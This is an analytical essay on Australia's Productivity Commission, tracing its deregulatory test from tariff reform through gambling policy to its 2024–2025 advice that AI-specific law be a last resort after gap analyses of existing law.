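# Australia's Productivity Commission: its view of regulation and its advice on AI

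## The Productivity Commission and its test for when to regulate

The Productivity Commission is the Australian Government's independent adviser on economic, social and environmental policy. It holds inquiries, publishes research and recommends changes to law, mostly to raise productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. Its general view of regulation is that government should act only on evidence of a problem that existing law cannot handle, and should then use the least costly rule that works. In 2024 and 2025 the Commission applied this view to artificial intelligence (AI) and advised that laws aimed specifically at AI should be a last resort. The view is much older than this advice and grew out of a long Australian argument about tariffs.

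### An adviser that cannot make law

The Commission's powers come from the *Productivity Commission Act 1998*. Its functions include holding inquiries into matters the minister refers to it, advising the minister on request, and doing research on its own initiative. None of its functions under the Act allows it to make or enforce regulations.

An inquiry begins when the minister, at present the Treasurer, sends terms of reference. The Commission advertises the inquiry, takes submissions and may hold hearings, normally in public. It then reports to the minister, who must put the report before both houses of Parliament within 25 sitting days. This means a government cannot easily keep a report from the public, though it can ignore the advice. The Governor-General appoints the commissioners for terms of up to five years. At least one must know a lot about environmental conservation, another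 about the social effects of economic change, and another about Australian industry.

Section 8 of the Act lists ten matters to which the Commission "must have regard", including the need "to reduce regulation of industry". The clause covers state, territory and local council rules as well as national ones, but it applies only where cutting them fits the national government's social and economic goals. The Commission only has to weigh this need, along with consumers, employment, regional development and ecological sustainability. Still, the list leans towards less regulation, since none of the ten items is a need to regulate more. The same words were in the copy of section 8 that the Productivity Commission (2021) released 23 years later.

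The government negotiated with the Australian Democrats, a minor party, to get the Act through the Senate. The economist Judith Sloan (2015) writes that this led to several "strange provisions" but judges that the core of the bill survived.

### From tariffs to regulation in general

A tariff is a tax on imports that lets local producers charge their customers more. From the early 1920s a Tariff Board advised Australian governments on how much protection each industry should get, product by product. *Australian Trade Liberalisation Policy* (Jones 2016), a critical history of the Commission and its forerunners, dates the shift away from protection to the 1960s. Alf Rattigan, a senior customs official who became the Board's chairman in 1963, came to want the whole system cut back.

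Rattigan measured protection by its effective rate, a concept that the economist Max Corden developed. Suppose a product sells for $100 on the world market and a local factory makes it from $60 of materials, adding $40 of value. A 20% tariff on the product lets the factory charge $120. If the materials are duty-free, the value the factory adds rises from $40 to $60, so the effective rate of protection is 50%, even though the published tariff is 20%. In general, the effective rate is (*t* − *as*)/(1 − *a*), where *t* is the tariff on the product, *s* the tariff on its materials, and *a* the share of materials in the product's world price.

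With this measure Rattigan could rank industries and ask why the public was paying so much to keep some of them going. The Board's annual report for 1966–67 proposed sorting industries into bands and marking those above 50% as high-cost. In July 1973 the Whitlam Government cut every tariff by a quarter, on the advice of a committee that Rattigan chaired.

The Industries Assistance Commission replaced the Board at the start of 1974. Its founding statute, the *Industries Assistance Commission Act 1973*, already covered more than tariffs. It defined assistance to include any act that would "directly or indirectly" help a person carry on a business or bring that person a financial benefit. That breadth mattered later because regulation can have effects like those of a tariff. A licence that keeps rivals out of a trade does roughly for the licence-holder what a tariff does for a manufacturer.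 It raises prices, so a small group gains a good deal while many people each bear a small cost they may never notice. A rule that burdens an industry hurts that industry instead of helping it, but it too draws labour and capital away from uses that buyers might value more. An economist who has learned to ask who pays for a tariff will therefore ask the same about a licence or a safety standard.

The statutes show this widening and some resistance to it. After a downturn, Parliament passed the *Industries Assistance Commission Amendment Act 1978*, which required the Commission to report how much assistance an industry would need to maintain its existing activity and jobs, and to explain why if it recommended less. The *Industries Assistance Commission Amendment Act 1984* repealed that requirement, stated expressly that service industries counted as industries, and set the aim of competitive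 industries that could operate with "minimum levels of assistance". The guideline on reducing regulation first appears in the *Industry Commission Act 1989*, which created the Commission's successor. The 1989 Act described reducing regulation as a "desire" of the government, and the wording changed to "need" in 1998.

According to its own short guide, the Productivity Commission replaced the Industry Commission and two smaller bodies, the Bureau of Industry Economics and the Economic Planning Advisory Commission. The 1998 Act dropped the 1989 Act's rule that a minister generally could not change a tariff, or grant an industry long-term aid, without a recent report from the Industry Commission.

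The Commission inherited its outlook through people as much as through statutes. Gary Banks, its first chairman, had worked for the Tariff Board and both its successors, according to a biographical note from the Productivity Commission (2010), and in 2006 he also headed the government's Regulation Taskforce. A later chairman, Peter Harris, said in 2015 that trade reform was "in our DNA".

The value of this inheritance is open to dispute. The Productivity Commission (2020) associates the tariff cuts with faster productivity growth in both farming and manufacturing, and reports that farm output rose by about 65% after 1990 while the labour and capital used to produce it fell by 9%. Much else changed in those decades, so the association does not show that the tariff cuts caused the growth. Jones objects that Rattigan's economists had a theory of how to allocate resources but none of how industries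 develop, and that a body with such habits was poorly equipped for the wide range of subjects governments later gave it. The second objection bears on AI, because a method that worked for removing tariffs, whose costs were measurable, may work less well where the harm is hard to measure and the remedy would be to add regulation.

### Market failure and the net benefit test

The method starts from the presumption that anyone who wants to interfere in a trade two adults have agreed to must give a reason, because both adults probably expect to gain from it. The usual reason is a market failure, a situation in which voluntary exchange leaves people worse off than they could be. Textbooks give four main kinds of market failure.

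- Costs to outsiders, which economists call negative externalities. A factory and its customers may both be happy with a price that ignores the smoke. The Commission's example in *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the inquiry report that contains its main advice on AI, is personal data: two firms can profit from sharing it while the person it describes loses privacy.
- Unequal information. A buyer who cannot judge the quality of a medicine or a used car may pay for something harmful or worthless, and honest sellers may be unable to prove that theirs is better.
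- Market power. A seller with no serious rivals can raise prices or let quality slip without losing many customers.
- Public goods, such as flood defences. People who do not pay still benefit, so private firms supply too little.

Governments also regulate for reasons outside this list, fairness above all. A market can work perfectly well and still leave some people very poor.

The first step of the test is to find a market failure, and the second is to show that government can improve matters. Regulators may know less than the firms they regulate, or may come to serve those firms' interests. A rule may be impossible to enforce, or may move the harm elsewhere. Because of these problems, which economists call government failure, the right comparison is between an imperfect market and an imperfect rule. The third step is to set out the options, including better enforcement of existing law and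 doing nothing. The last is to choose the option with the largest net benefit, meaning the harm it prevents minus its costs, measured against what would happen without it.

Suppose a harm costs the community $100 million a year. Parliament can pass a broad rule, narrowly amend an existing law, or do nothing.

| Option | Share of harm prevented | Benefit a year | Cost a year | Net benefit a year |
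|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Broad rule | 30% | $30m | $40m | −$10m |
| Narrow amendment | 25% | $25m | $10m | +$15m |

The broad rule prevents more harm but leaves the community worse off than no rule at all. Even if its cost fell to $28 million, and its benefits exceeded its costs by $2 million, it would still be the wrong choice, because the amendment has a net benefit of $15 million. Doing nothing is always the cheapest course, so "least costly" makes sense only as a comparison among rules that achieve the same goal. Where rules achieve different amounts, as here, the choice should depend on net benefit.

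The answer also depends heavily on the first number, the estimate of harm. With the other figures unchanged, the broad rule breaks even when the harm reaches about $133 million a year, and it becomes a better option than the amendment above $600 million. Someone who thinks the harm has been badly underestimated can therefore accept every step of the test and still want the broad rule. In practice, the costs of a rule are often easier to count than the harm it prevents, because firms can report what they spend on compliance but nobody has a record of the accidents that did not happen. An analyst who counts only what is easy to count will bias the result against regulation, although the test itself does not require this.

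### Where the test is written down

The test is older than the Commission, and others use it too. In the Competition Principles Agreement of April 1995, part of a programme called National Competition Policy, Australia's governments agreed that a law should restrict competition only if the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and the law's aim can't be achieved without the restriction. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to restrict competition. The 1998 Act refers to the agreement by name, and the Commission later examined the whole programme in its *Review of National Competition Policy Reforms* (2005).

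A second source is impact analysis, which Australian government agencies must complete before proposing a significant rule. Under the current Commonwealth requirements, an agency must describe the problem, explain why government should act, compare options and estimate the net benefit of each, which is essentially the test above. The Commission once helped to check that agencies met such requirements, and it published a separate assessment of their compliance alongside its annual report for 1998–99.

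By the end of the 1990s the Commission was organising its own work in the same way. The policy framework in *Australia's Gambling Industries* (1999) starts with whether there is a clear rationale for regulating, then allows for government failure, covers the design of good rules, and ends with the goal of "maximising net community benefits". The 2025 report on AI is briefer. It draws on a 2005 list of seven principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for the view that regulation should minimise market distortions and have benefits that outweigh its costs. The Commission adds that government should pursue any regulatory goal "at lowest possible cost", and that new laws should bring net benefits compared with "real-world counterfactuals". Its procedure for AI, which begins by checking what existing law already covers, applies the third step of the test.

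### Poker machines and the liberal label

The Commission does not oppose regulation as such, though the views described above can make it look like an economic liberal, one that trusts markets and wants government out of them. The economist John Quiggin (2023) goes further and calls its trajectory "a microcosm of the history of neoliberalism", from policy revolution to dominant ideology to near-irrelevance. But the Commission asked for much more regulation of gambling, an industry with willing customers, large revenues and many employees.

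Most Australian states and territories loosened their gambling laws in the 1990s. Spending surged, and so did the harm to some gamblers and their families. In the 2010 report of its second national inquiry, the Commission put the social cost at $4.7 billion or more, according to Pro Bono Australia (2010), a news service for charities. Problem gamblers accounted for around 40% of the money spent on gaming machines. The industry took in more than $19 billion and supported more than 145,000 jobs.

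*Gambling* (2010) recommended specific and intrusive rules for gambling machines. The machines then accepted up to $10,000 in cash at a time, and the Commission wanted to lower that limit to $20. It also wanted to cut the maximum bet from $5 or $10 to about $1 per push of the button, and to require longer and earlier shutdowns in hotels and clubs. It called for a system, to be in place within six years, that would let players set binding limits on their losses. According to the NZ Herald, the lower bet limit would have cut the most a player could lose in an hour from about A$1,200 to about A$120.

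The net benefit test explains these proposals better than the label does. The measured harm was large, and it fell heavily on a group whose members were often not choosing freely in any ordinary sense. Recreational players typically bet at low intensity, so a $1 limit would affect most of them little. A binding limit that players set for themselves interferes even less with people who don't have a gambling problem. The same inquiry also supported looser regulation where its evidence did. Its draft report, as summarised by the online policy library APO, proposed more competition in betting on races and sport, and found that Australia's ban on online gaming was not working because Australians were gambling abroad.

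So the label describes the Commission's starting point but does not predict what it will recommend. By 2010 the Commission had more than a decade of evidence on gambling, because the harm had already happened. The case shows that the Commission will recommend strict rules when harm is documented, but it is much weaker evidence of what the Commission would do about a harm that is still only a forecast.

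The Commission's general view of regulation has not softened since the AI report. Its interim report of 5 November 2026, *Reducing barriers to business dynamism*, finds that Australian businesses now start up and close down less often than in past decades, and counts regulation among the causes of friction. Commissioner Alison Roberts said that company boards spent 55% of their time on compliance in 2025, up from 24% ten years earlier. By the Commission's own test, that figure cannot show that any particular rule should go, because it measures only the burden of the rules and leaves out what they prevent.

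Most of the proposals are milder than the statistic might suggest. Roberts spoke of finding ways to "safely cut back on regulation", and the main regulatory reforms would make rules easier to find and follow and mean firms don't have to give government the same information twice. The Commission would also add to insolvency law by setting out the system's purpose and principles in it. Submissions close on 11 December 2026, and public hearings follow in February 2027.

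## Gap analysis and technology-neutral law applied to AI

The Commission worked out how its test would apply to AI nearly two years before it gave its main advice. Its *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024) is a set of three research papers on the uptake of AI, its regulation and data policy. In the regulation paper, the Commission argues that a new technology does not necessarily require new rules, because existing law already deals with many of the harms AI might cause. For example, European officials worried about AI that plays inaudible sounds to keep truck drivers at the wheel for too long. Australia already limits driving hours, so the Commission saw no need for another rule. However, the limit would not protect a tired driver whom the sounds kept going within legal hours. When the Commission released the papers on 1 February 2024, Commissioner Stephen King said AI would probably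 expose gaps in the law, but he warned against pre-empting them with "overzealous lawmaking".

The 2025 inquiry report kept most of the 2024 paper's approach. The Productivity Commission still starts from particular uses of AI, compares the risk with what would happen without AI, and looks to existing law first. The report also called on the government to search the law for gaps, whereas the 2024 paper had only offered a guide for anyone considering a new rule. The 2025 chapter on AI leaves out a safeguard the Commission wanted in 2024, which was to review every technology-specific rule after about five years and then either confirm or remove it.

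That chapter also argues from harms and legal gaps and never mentions market failure, the starting point of the Commission's general test. The 2024 papers do make the link. The regulation paper says the role of regulators should "reflect areas of market failure" and exclude risks that businesses and customers have in effect accepted. The paper on uptake describes two such failures without using the term. Firms may rush to adopt AI because they do not bear the full cost when it goes wrong, and buyers may not be able to tell how secure or accurate a product is.

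Competition or a firm's concern for its reputation may already control a risk that the law does not cover, so a gap in the law is not by itself a reason to fill it. An analyst who never asks about market failure can miss this, but one who starts from harm will at least notice discrimination by employers, which can happen even in a perfectly competitive labour market.

### The sequence of questions

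A gap analysis is a review of whether existing law covers a harm that AI causes or worsens, and of how to fix any gaps. In the Productivity Commission's version, the reviewer first establishes how people use AI or soon will, whether that use raises the risk of serious harm, and who can reduce the risk. The reviewer always compares AI with a realistic alternative. For instance, the Commission would judge a self-driving car against a competent human driver rather than a standard of no road deaths. The reviewer then asks three questions about the law.

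1. Where could there be gaps? The law may not cover the harm, or AI may expose an old flaw in it. AI may also make the law hard to enforce, or replace the human worker or operator whom the law assumes.
2. Can existing legal frameworks close the gap? Parliament might clarify or amend a statute, and governments might use an existing institution or build up a regulator's skills.
3. What new law might be needed? It should pass the net benefit test. It should also be technology-neutral, meaning that it addresses a harm whatever tool causes it, and it should add as little as possible to what the major economies require.

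A reviewer who finds an adequate answer at one question has no reason to go on to the next.

Answering the second question depends heavily on regulators, who may not have the money or staff for the job. The industry department conceded in 2024 that they might put off AI reforms for lack of resources or technical skill. The Productivity Commission's *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) argues in reply that such decisions are "ultimately within governments' control", so governments should fund existing regulators properly before they turn to new AI legislation. This is a fair answer to anyone who proposes a new law instead of funding, because the new law would need enforcing too. But the whole approach then depends on spending that the Commission has not costed.

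### Recommendation 1.1 and the reforms already waiting

In Recommendation 1.1 of the 2025 report, the Commission advises the government to complete, publish and act on the current gap analyses as soon as possible, and to immediately begin those that have not started. Any resulting rule should be proportionate to the risk, technology-neutral where possible and outcomes-based, meaning it requires a result, such as no unfair treatment, rather than a particular process. The agency that already knows the field should do each review, working with policy departments and the government's new AI Safety Institute.

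Some of this work had begun. The 2024–25 Budget provided just under $40 million over five years for AI policy, including work to clarify existing laws. A consultation paper from the TGA, the medicines regulator, lists health and aged care regulation, consumer law and copyright as the first priorities. By December 2025 the health department, the TGA and the Treasury had finished reviews. The Reserve Bank and the banking regulator were watching AI but had not announced public reviews.

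The Commission wants the full set of reviews to cover most areas of civil and criminal law. Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025), in *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, call a search on that scale "Herculean" and unnecessary. Writing for the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, they propose checking only the areas where AI poses the greatest risk. They think it is already fairly clear where reform should start, because two well-studied reforms had still not been made when they wrote in September 2025. These were a second round of changes to privacy law and a legal framework for automated decisions by government, which a royal commission had recommended after Robodebt.

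Robodebt, an automated scheme to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients, produced inaccurate results and broke the law. Davis and colleagues report that the government expected it to save $1.7 billion over five years, but it led to $2.4 billion in payouts. The scheme used a crude calculation rather than AI, so it is evidence about automated decisions without proper checks, and only indirectly about machine learning. Sheard, Suzor and colleagues, in *Submission to Productivity Commission Pillar 3*, complain more broadly that the Commission's interim report disregarded many recent findings by regulators, departments and law reform bodies.

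In its final report, the Commission proposes a single duty to handle personal information fairly and reasonably, which would eventually replace the more detailed principles in the current Privacy Act. It responds to the criticism that its approach causes delay by arguing that making sure existing laws apply properly is itself urgent, and that nobody can design good new rules without knowing where the gaps are. The critics have the better case on automated government decisions, which the report's AI chapter does not cover. Gap analysis does not require a government to re-examine a gap that has already been studied.

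### The medical-device review

The Commission takes its model of a good gap analysis from the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. The TGA ran a consultation, *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), from 12 September to 20 October, asking among other things whether the definitions in its Act and regulations should change. It published the outcome as *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Gordon, Wolbers and colleagues (2025), in *TGA publishes consultation findings*, say that this was released on 25 July 2025 and that the consultation received 53 responses.

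The TGA found that its legislation was largely suitable for AI but needed some targeted changes. It called for an urgent review of digital mental health tools. It also looked at digital scribes, software that drafts a doctor's notes of a consultation, and found that they frequently offered diagnoses and treatment options as well, according to The Medical Republic's *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review*. Scribes that do this are medical devices under the existing definition and need approval before sale. The law therefore already covered them, and the remaining work was to tell sellers about the rule and enforce it. *Healthcare software*, a July 2026 article by the law firm Clayton Utz, reports that the TGA has since published guidance on when its rules apply and made medical software one of 12 enforcement priorities for 2026 and 2027.

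The Productivity Commission calls the TGA's review particularly rigorous and suggests it as a template. The TGA worked through one statute and sorted its findings by the kind of fix needed, from legislative changes to better guidance, so readers can link each finding to the relevant instrument. The Commission would like later reviews to also specify which AI harm each change would address and who should do any follow-up work.

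The template may not work as well in other areas of law. The TGA can keep an unapproved device off the market, but most software sellers face no similar control. A review of employment law would start with far weaker regulatory powers and would probably find bigger gaps. The TGA's review also took more than ten months from the opening of consultation to publication, covered only one Act, and concluded that many points needed more review. That is slow for something the Commission wants done urgently across most of the law, even setting aside the objection that AI changes too fast for this kind of study.

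### Four kinds of gap

The Commission sorts the gaps that AI can open into four kinds, with different remedies.

AI can create new harms or make rare ones common. Faking a sexual image of someone used to be difficult and expensive, and AI made it very cheap. Parliament responded with the *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024*, which made it a crime to distribute sexual images of someone without their consent, whether real or fake. The Commission approves of this law because it applies regardless of the software used and targets the harm rather than how the AI works. For the same reason, the offence doesn't directly regulate the software that made such images cheap.

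A second kind of gap arises when the law clearly covers what a person does but may not cover the same act done with AI. The Treasury's review of consumer law found that the definition of "manufacturer" may need amending to make clear what each business in an AI supply chain owes to consumers. The TGA found the same problem with "manufacturer" and "sponsor" in its own Act. In 2024 the Productivity Commission described, for example, a developer that sells a complete system to a second company, which then trains it further on its own data. If the product later hurts someone, a definition written for factories may not settle which company made it.

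Some harms, such as fraud, are illegal whether or not AI is used, but AI makes them much more likely. For these, the Commission would first try better enforcement or higher penalties, and would consider a technology-specific law only if those failed. It is uncertain how much fraud AI adds. Davis and colleagues cite a rise of more than 25% in Australian scam losses in early 2025, which they attribute to AI, and suggest an extra cost of about $500 million a year. That is roughly a quarter of the 2024 total of just over $2 billion, so the estimate assumes that AI caused the whole rise and that the rise will last. But losses fell by almost 26% in 2024, when AI tools were also spreading.

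A gap is hardest to close when the law forbids a harm but the victim cannot show who is liable. Responsibility may lie with the developer, the firm that deployed the system or the person who used it, and it is hard to prove what caused the harm if nobody can see how the system reached its output. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, told the inquiry that the complexity and opacity of AI make existing law "extremely difficult" to apply. It wants an overarching AI statute so that existing laws can work.

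The Productivity Commission answers that this is not true of all laws and that no single remedy will suit every liability problem. The mandatory guardrails, a since-dropped government proposal for binding duties on high-risk AI, would have been unnecessary in some cases and insufficient in others. The Commission accepts that some existing laws may need AI-specific measures to support them, and wants gap analyses to identify which ones.

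This is a good argument against one rigid rule for everything, but it relies heavily on the reviews. A lawyer can find an ambiguous definition by reading a statute. To learn whether an injured person could prove a case, someone has to try to build one from the records companies keep. Davis and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem with a presumption that whoever is responsible for a decision made with AI is liable for its effects unless they can show otherwise. They would put the presumption in an AI statute, but Parliament could word it to cover decisions made with any tool, which would fit the Commission's preference for technology-neutral law.

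### A hiring tool that discriminates

The Productivity Commission mentions employers whose reckless use of AI leads them to discriminate against job applicants, a useful example for illustrating the whole sequence. Suppose a firm receives applications from 500 men and 500 women who are equally well qualified. Its recruiters used to shortlist 100 of the men and 80 of the women. The firm then buys software trained on its past hiring, and the software shortlists 100 men and 60 women.

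The first step is to measure the added harm. A fair process would have shortlisted 100 women, the recruiters would have shortlisted 80, and the software shortlisted 60. The Commission would count only the difference of 20 between the recruiters and the software. Software that shortlisted 90 women would count as an improvement, though it would still be unfair. This comparison is only for deciding whether the country needs a new rule, and does not excuse an employer who breaks the existing one.

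The next question is who can reduce the risk. The applicants could not, but the developer chose how to build and test the software, and the employer decided to rely on it and could have checked the shortlists.

Australian law already prohibits discrimination in hiring, whatever method the employer uses, so the law as written has no gap. But it is hard to enforce, because a rejected woman may not know that software was involved and is unlikely to see figures for the other applicants. The problem is therefore mostly establishing liability. The existing regulator could publish guidance on how to check such tools and bring a test case, and Parliament could state in the current Act that an employer is responsible for the choices its software makes.

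If all this failed, the Commission would look for a new neutral law, such as a duty on every employer to record why it rejected each applicant. That would burden a café owner who reads ten applications by hand as well as a firm that runs thousands through software. A duty to test hiring software for bias might prevent more harm at a lower total cost, but it is technology-specific, so the Commission would consider it only if neutral rules were not feasible or not adequate. A neutral rule can be feasible and adequate but still cost more, so the preference for neutrality can conflict with the net benefit test.

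### The case for neutral law, and the exception for cars

The Commission has three main arguments for neutrality. The first is that a neutral law outlasts the technology. A ban on discrimination in hiring will still apply when employers replace today's software, whereas a rule about a particular kind of model may soon be obsolete. The usual objection is that courts take years to settle how existing laws apply to new technology. The Commission agreed in 2024 that this process is slow and uncertain, but pointed out that courts would also have to interpret a new AI statute, with no earlier cases to guide them.

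Neutral law also avoids the loopholes that come from naming a technology. If a rule names one, developers can redesign a product to escape the definition, and the rule misses anyone who causes the same harm by other means. But neutral laws can have other loopholes. Price-fixing law forbids rival firms to agree on prices. It names no technology, but it assumes that people do the agreeing. If the rivals all hand their pricing to the same algorithm, it is not obvious that they have agreed on anything, and the Commission noted an international debate on the point.

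The third argument is that an AI-only rule discourages firms from using AI even where an older method does just as much harm. This is persuasive when the two are about equally dangerous, but weaker when AI makes the harm much more likely, which the Commission accepts can happen with fraud.

The Productivity Commission also gives an exception to technology-neutral law. Before a model of car can be imported, it must meet the Australian Design Rules, which apply only to vehicles. The Commission says the government judged that neutral law would not do enough about defects and malfunctions. That judgment makes sense because buyers can't inspect the engineering, a design mistake goes into every car of that model, and compensation can't help someone who has died in a crash. Some AI products may share those features. In 2024 the Commission said efficient AI regulation would "follow a similar approach"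 to car regulation, which requires makers to meet standards and drivers to hold licences before anything goes wrong, and uses recalls and liability when something does.

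## The case for AI-specific law only as a last resort

In 2024 the Australian Government proposed rules for AI called the mandatory guardrails. These ten duties would have made companies take precautions before anything went wrong, as car regulation does. The Productivity Commission opposed making them law, and its reasons became its main case against AI-specific regulation in general.

### Ten duties for high-risk AI

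The government set out the guardrails in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), a consultation paper that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released in September. They would have bound developers and deployers of AI in high-risk settings, and covered testing, transparency and accountability. Abbott's *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024) lists duties that include testing models, keeping humans involved and letting people challenge automated decisions. The tenth guardrail was a conformity assessment, which certifies that an organisation has met the guardrails. The department said its consultations had shown that Australia's regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI.

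The Productivity Commission did not object to most of the content of the proposed mandatory guardrails. The government had already issued a nearly identical set as voluntary guidance, which the Commission thought reasonable, especially for small businesses without their own risk procedures. Many large organisations said they already did something similar, so a mandate would have changed little for them apart from adding the work of proving compliance.

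The Commission's main complaint, that the guardrails ignored existing law, was overstated but partly right. The guardrails would have applied to every high-risk use of AI, even where current rules or a new technology-neutral law could control the risk. For example, the TGA found that its rules for medical devices already had close parallels to all ten guardrails, so a device maker might have had to prove the same things twice. The department offered three legal options: writing the guardrails into existing regulatory frameworks, passing a framework law and amending existing statutes, or passing a single AI Act. The first could have avoided much of this duplication. But all three started from the same ten duties, and the government had only begun to review which areas of law needed them.

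The Commission also objected to the proposed treatment of general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks. The department proposed to class every such model above an unspecified technical threshold as high-risk, because nobody could foresee all the ways people might use it. Depending on the threshold, the rule could have covered ChatGPT, Claude and Grok even when someone was only drafting an email. The criticism was fair, but the rule was unfinished and consultations are meant to settle such details. A high threshold would also have applied to very few developers.

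The Commission's remaining complaint was that the guardrails regulated processes instead of outcomes. A company can do all the required tests and paperwork and still sell a harmful product. However, test records can help an injured person prove who was at fault.

### From a pause to a last resort

The Productivity Commission first made this case in its interim report of August 2025. In draft recommendations, it advised the government to consider AI-specific regulation only where existing frameworks could not be sufficiently adapted and technology-neutral rules were not feasible. It also advised the government to pause work on the mandatory guardrails until the gap analyses were complete.

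The final report of 10 December 2025 replaces these two with a single Recommendation 1.2. It drops the pause, since there was no longer anything to pause, and applies the last-resort rule to economy-wide laws such as the EU's AI Act and the old guardrails proposal. The Productivity Commission also widened the exception to allow AI-specific law where neutral rules are not feasible or "cannot adequately mitigate the risk of harm".

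If a neutral law could feasibly prevent a tenth of some harm, the draft wording would have ruled out an AI-specific law. Under the final wording, the government can consider one if it thinks a tenth is not enough. The discussion in the interim report had already used this test of adequacy, so the change probably corrected the wording rather than reflecting a new view. But the Commission does not say how much protection is adequate, and people who agree on the facts could still disagree about that.

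Between the two reports, on 2 December, the government released its National AI Plan. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, call the government's decision not to go ahead with the guardrails "a major reversal". The Plan's section on harms, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), relies instead on Australia's existing and "largely technology-neutral" law. The law firm Maddocks points out that the Plan still allows for targeted reforms or new laws as risks emerge.

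The final report came out eight days after this reversal, so it cannot have caused it. The draft, which had been public for four months, might have. The government went further than the draft recommended by dropping the guardrails altogether. But business groups also wanted a delay, and ministers may already have been moving towards the same decision. The government did not always follow the Commission. It ruled out a copyright exception for AI before the Commission had given its final advice on one, and in December the Commission was still asking it to commit explicitly to the last-resort rule.

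The Commission argues for that rule on the grounds that AI is likely to bring large economic gains, that burdensome regulation deters the innovation behind them, and that a new economy-wide law would make firms less certain about what they may do. The argument also assumes that the harm left unprevented during the reviews will be smaller than the losses from acting early, which the Commission supports less fully. It says few of AI's risks are wholly new, but it doesn't estimate how much harm would go unprevented.

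### How much AI might add to the economy

The Productivity Commission expects AI to raise multifactor productivity, which measures output relative to labour and capital combined, by more than 2.3% over ten years. Estimates in the studies it reviewed range from about 0.5% to 13%. The lowest estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, and the Commission reached its own figure by revising two of his assumptions. Both calculations multiply the share of the economy that AI affects by the average gain where firms use it.

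| Step | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could help with | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 70% |
| Share of the economy affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain where firms use AI | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Total gain over ten years | 0.53% | 2.3% |

Acemoglu's 23% is based on 2022 computing prices and on each firm building its own system. The Commission raised it because computing is getting cheaper and one supplier can sell the same system to many firms. The Commission also assumed that half of all uses would save capital, such as office space and laptops, as well as labour. These changes are reasonable, but most of the evidence on individual tasks came from earlier models, as the Commission notes, so the result may well be too low by now.

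Dividing 2.3% by labour's share of income, 53%, gives a rise in labour productivity of about 4.3%, which the Commission values at $116 billion of GDP, or $4,400 a person. The $116 billion is 4.3% of one year's GDP, so it is the increase in annual output once the gains have arrived, not the total gain over the decade. A gain of 0.5% instead of 2.3% would still be worth about $26 billion.

So the first premise is sound, but it does not show how to regulate AI. The $116 billion calculation does not depend on whether Australia passes an AI law, and the Commission says in an appendix that it could not directly estimate the effect of AI reforms. When it launched the interim report, it presented the figure alongside Commissioner Stephen King's warning that economy-wide AI rules could limit "a potentially enormous growth opportunity", so a reader could easily conclude that the whole sum was at stake.

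The relevant number is how much of the gain a particular law would add or remove. If a law cut the share of tasks where using AI is profitable from 70% to 60%, the Commission's estimated gain would shrink by a seventh, or about $17 billion of annual output. But the department argued that low public trust slows adoption. If a law built enough trust to raise the share to 75%, annual output would be about $8 billion higher. Nobody has shown which of these scenarios is closer to what the guardrails would do.

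### What European privacy law can show

The Productivity Commission cites the following findings from studies of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a strict privacy law backed by large fines, as evidence that regulation deters innovation.

- In one survey, firms with at least 5,000 employees spent an average of more than US$3 million on adapting to the law. Smaller firms bore a proportionally heavier burden.
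- Compared with the United States, European firms stored 26% less data, and investment in technology ventures fell by 24%.
- The profits of data-intensive European firms fell by 1.9 percentage points.
- The number of new apps entering the global market halved.
- Firms moved away from radical innovations and towards small improvements.

The Commission cautions that most of the studies cover a short period, so the effects may have faded as firms adapted, and that changes in market concentration may have caused some of them. It adds that comparisons with the United States could understate the damage, because many American firms also had to comply with the GDPR.

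The findings are strong evidence that a broad and demanding law can slow innovation, but they measure only the law's harms. A fall in data storage may be partly what the law was meant to achieve, and the Commission accepts that protecting consumers will always stifle some innovation. Its own net benefit test requires weighing these figures against the privacy that Europeans gained.

A bigger problem with using the GDPR to argue against AI-specific law is that the GDPR is largely technology-neutral. It protects personal data whatever software an organisation uses. It therefore cannot show that AI-specific law deters innovation more than neutral law does, and it suggests that neutral law can be expensive too. The Commission could reply that the GDPR's detailed procedures are the problem. That would be a good argument for outcomes-based rules, but Parliament could also write such rules into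 an AI-specific law.

The EU's AI Act would be a better test, but its rules for high-risk systems were not yet in force when the Commission reported, so nobody could measure their effect on investment.

### Uncertainty with and without a new law

The Commission's third premise is that a new overarching law would make firms less sure of their obligations, at least at first. Courts might have to interpret it, and it could overlap with existing law. The Commission adds that even the threat of regulation can put off investment. MYOB, a software company, told the inquiry it wanted to know what was happening with the guardrails, when they might apply and who in the supply chain would bear the legal risk. Montu, a healthcare company, said unclear guidelines and liability made firms hesitate to adopt AI. It feared regulatory overreach but said a lack of clear rules was also risky.

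These companies were mostly complaining about a question the government had left open, which a decision either way would have helped settle. Their evidence is a better argument for deciding quickly than for rejecting the guardrails. The technology industry's association, the AIIA, changed its position. In September 2024 it welcomed the guardrails and urged the government to introduce them before the next election (AIIA 2024). In 2025 it told the inquiry that continuing uncertainty was dampening investment, and the Commission lists it among the groups that wanted mandatory rules to wait for the gap analyses.

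Most business groups took that view, including the Business Council of Australia and the Tech Council. Unions, including the Australian Council of Trade Unions, and several child-safety organisations disagreed. Many of them said AI was developing so fast that the community needed dedicated legislation. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, took a position between the two. Its *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) called the government's paper "thoughtfully prepared". A year later the Law Council supported the gap analyses but had reservations about pausing AI-specific legislation while they were under way.

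A dispute between unions and employers shows how hard it can be to agree that a gap exists. Australian workplace agreements must require employers to consult staff about major changes likely to affect them significantly. Unions told the inquiry that this duty is not enough when employers bring in AI, but employer groups say it is. The Commission records the disagreement and does not take a side.

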